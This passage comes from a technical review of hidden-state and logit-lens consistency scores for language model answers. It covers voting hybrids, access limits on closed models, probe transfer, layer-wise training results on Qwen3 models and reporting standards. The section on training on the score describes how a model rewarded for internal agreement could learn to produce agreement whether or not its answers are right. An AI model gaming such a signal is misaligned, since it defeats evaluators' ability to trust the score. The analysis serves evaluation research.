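Much of the gain can be achieved using the text alone. Hidden states add between 0.05 and 0.78 points to the text-only version, depending on the model. The figures cover only questions on which a model's responses disagreed. If these made up a quarter of all questions, a gain of 1.84 points on them would shrink to 0.46 across the full set.

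Some of the improvement over plain voting probably comes from breaking ties. When two answers had equal support, the plain vote took the last one, so almost any informative score would have helped. This would also explain why the gains were larger with six responses than with 12, since ties are more common in small groups. The text-only version also breaks ties, so it is the fairer baseline. Jiang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the layer using half of the labelled questions, so the method also needs labels.

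Another hybrid method is meant to avoid sampling. *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a single run to predict whether a model that processes images and text will give the same answer to reworded or restyled versions of its input. If this works reliably, one run could replace a dozen. The paper finds useful signals in both the output logits and the hidden states, so the value of the hidden states depends on how much they improve on the logits. The prediction also doesn't show whether the answer is correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

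Both hybrids remain vulnerable to shared errors because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, a systematically wrong model may reach the same wrong answer by several routes with very similar hidden states.

### Closed models and models of different depth

A developer can record the hidden states of its own models, but outsiders can do so only if they have the weights or the developer grants access. A user who sees only a closed model's text can sample answers, reword questions and ask the model to check itself, but can't compute internal consistency, train a probe or apply the method of Jiang and colleagues. Any published layer-based score for a closed model therefore depends on the developer's own measurements unless an outside evaluator gets special access.

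Recording everything also takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of the 32-layer model above take about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 5,000-token response. Computing the score during generation avoids storing them, but requires choosing the readout and layers in advance.

Even with full access, scores from different models aren't directly comparable. Suppose that two models each have 32 layers, and that intermediate layers usually match the final answer only from layer 16 onward in the first model and from layer 30 onward in the second. Then 16 of the 31 intermediate layers match in the first model and two in the second, giving internal consistencies of about 0.52 and 0.06. A score of 0.3 would be unusually low for the first model and unusually high for the second.

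Model families may well differ in this way. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, used the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer of Qwen and Llama models. Entropy fell gradually in the Qwen models but dropped suddenly in the last three layers of the Llama models. Their formula for intermediate layers, as written, omits the final normalisation, so some of this difference could come from the length of the hidden states. A layer can have high entropy and still rank the final answer first, so these entropy measurements only suggest how agreement scores would differ.

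Probes trained on one model transfer poorly to others. When Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to GPT-2-Medium, its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. The reverse transfer gave 0.50, and transfers between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. The best layer also varied between models, from a little under halfway through Llama-3.2-3B to the last layer of GPT-2. An evaluator therefore has to choose layers and set thresholds again for each model, and probably after major updates to the same model.

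### Training on the score

If agreement correlates with correct answers, a developer might reward a model for it during training. The model could earn that reward by working out the right answer sooner or by never correcting an early guess. In the Sydney example, the model that corrects "True" to "False" after layer 24 has low agreement but gives the right answer. Training it for higher agreement could remove the correction and leave "True" as a confident wrong answer at every layer.

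Tan and colleagues ran a related experiment, though they rewarded correct answers rather than agreement. They began with a common method of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each problem and gives response $i$ the weight

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of four responses is right, it gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in positively weighted responses more likely and those in the others less likely.

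This normally changes the final-layer distribution. Tan and colleagues first applied it to the logit-lens distribution at layer 6 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, then trained the whole model as usual. The table shows the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.44 |
| Ordinary training only | 55.08 |
| 30 steps on layer 6, then ordinary training | 58.51 |
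| 50 steps on layer 6, then ordinary training | 42.11 |
| 70 steps on layer 6, then ordinary training | 9.89 |

Briefly training on layer 6 improved the result by 3.4 points, but after 50 steps the model was worse than at the start, and after 70 it was almost unable to solve the problems. The choice of layer also mattered in some models. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 66.36% when layer 6 was trained first, 64.23% with ordinary training, and 53.56% when layer 21 was trained first.

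During this training, the hidden state at layer 6 became more similar to those of the final layers. This similarity would partly reflect the training method, though an evaluator might take it as a sign of greater consistency. The divergence between layer 6's predictions and those of later layers stayed low at first, then grew at about the time the model's own predictions began to get worse.

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones after training. A direct test would reward agreement under one readout, then compare the agreement score's AUROC on new questions before and after training. It should also measure agreement under a readout not used in training. If the rewarded score rose while its AUROC fell towards 0.5, the model would have learned to produce agreement whether or not its answers were right.

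### What a study should report

Small measurement choices can change a layer-based score or even reverse a finding, so readers need enough detail to repeat the measurement and judge what it adds to scoring only the output.

- The readout, including its normalisation, any training data and any correction for a preferred answer. A second readout that can fail in different ways makes the result more convincing.
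- The layers, the total depth of the model and how the researchers chose the layers. Picking the best layer on the test questions inflates the result, so the choice should use separate data.
- The token positions. Cho and colleagues read the last token of an answer they supplied, while Jiang and colleagues read the point just before the model states its own choice. Success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the other.
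- A baseline that uses only final-layer confidence and has the same labels and the same kind of classifier. The study should also test whether adding the layer score improves on this baseline.
- Results on held-out questions and on at least one dataset from a different source. A random split of TruthfulQA would have hidden the near-chance transfer that Cho and colleagues found.
- A causal check on the running model, if the study claims that the model uses what the readout finds. Cho and colleagues added their probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it wrote, and its error rate ranged from 61% to 52% depending on the sign and strength of the change, while random directions had almost no effect. They graded these answers by word overlap with the reference answers, so a change in wording could account for part of the shift. Their two other checks removed or swapped parts of saved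 hidden states and then re-tested a classifier, which shows what the classifier relies on but not what the model does.
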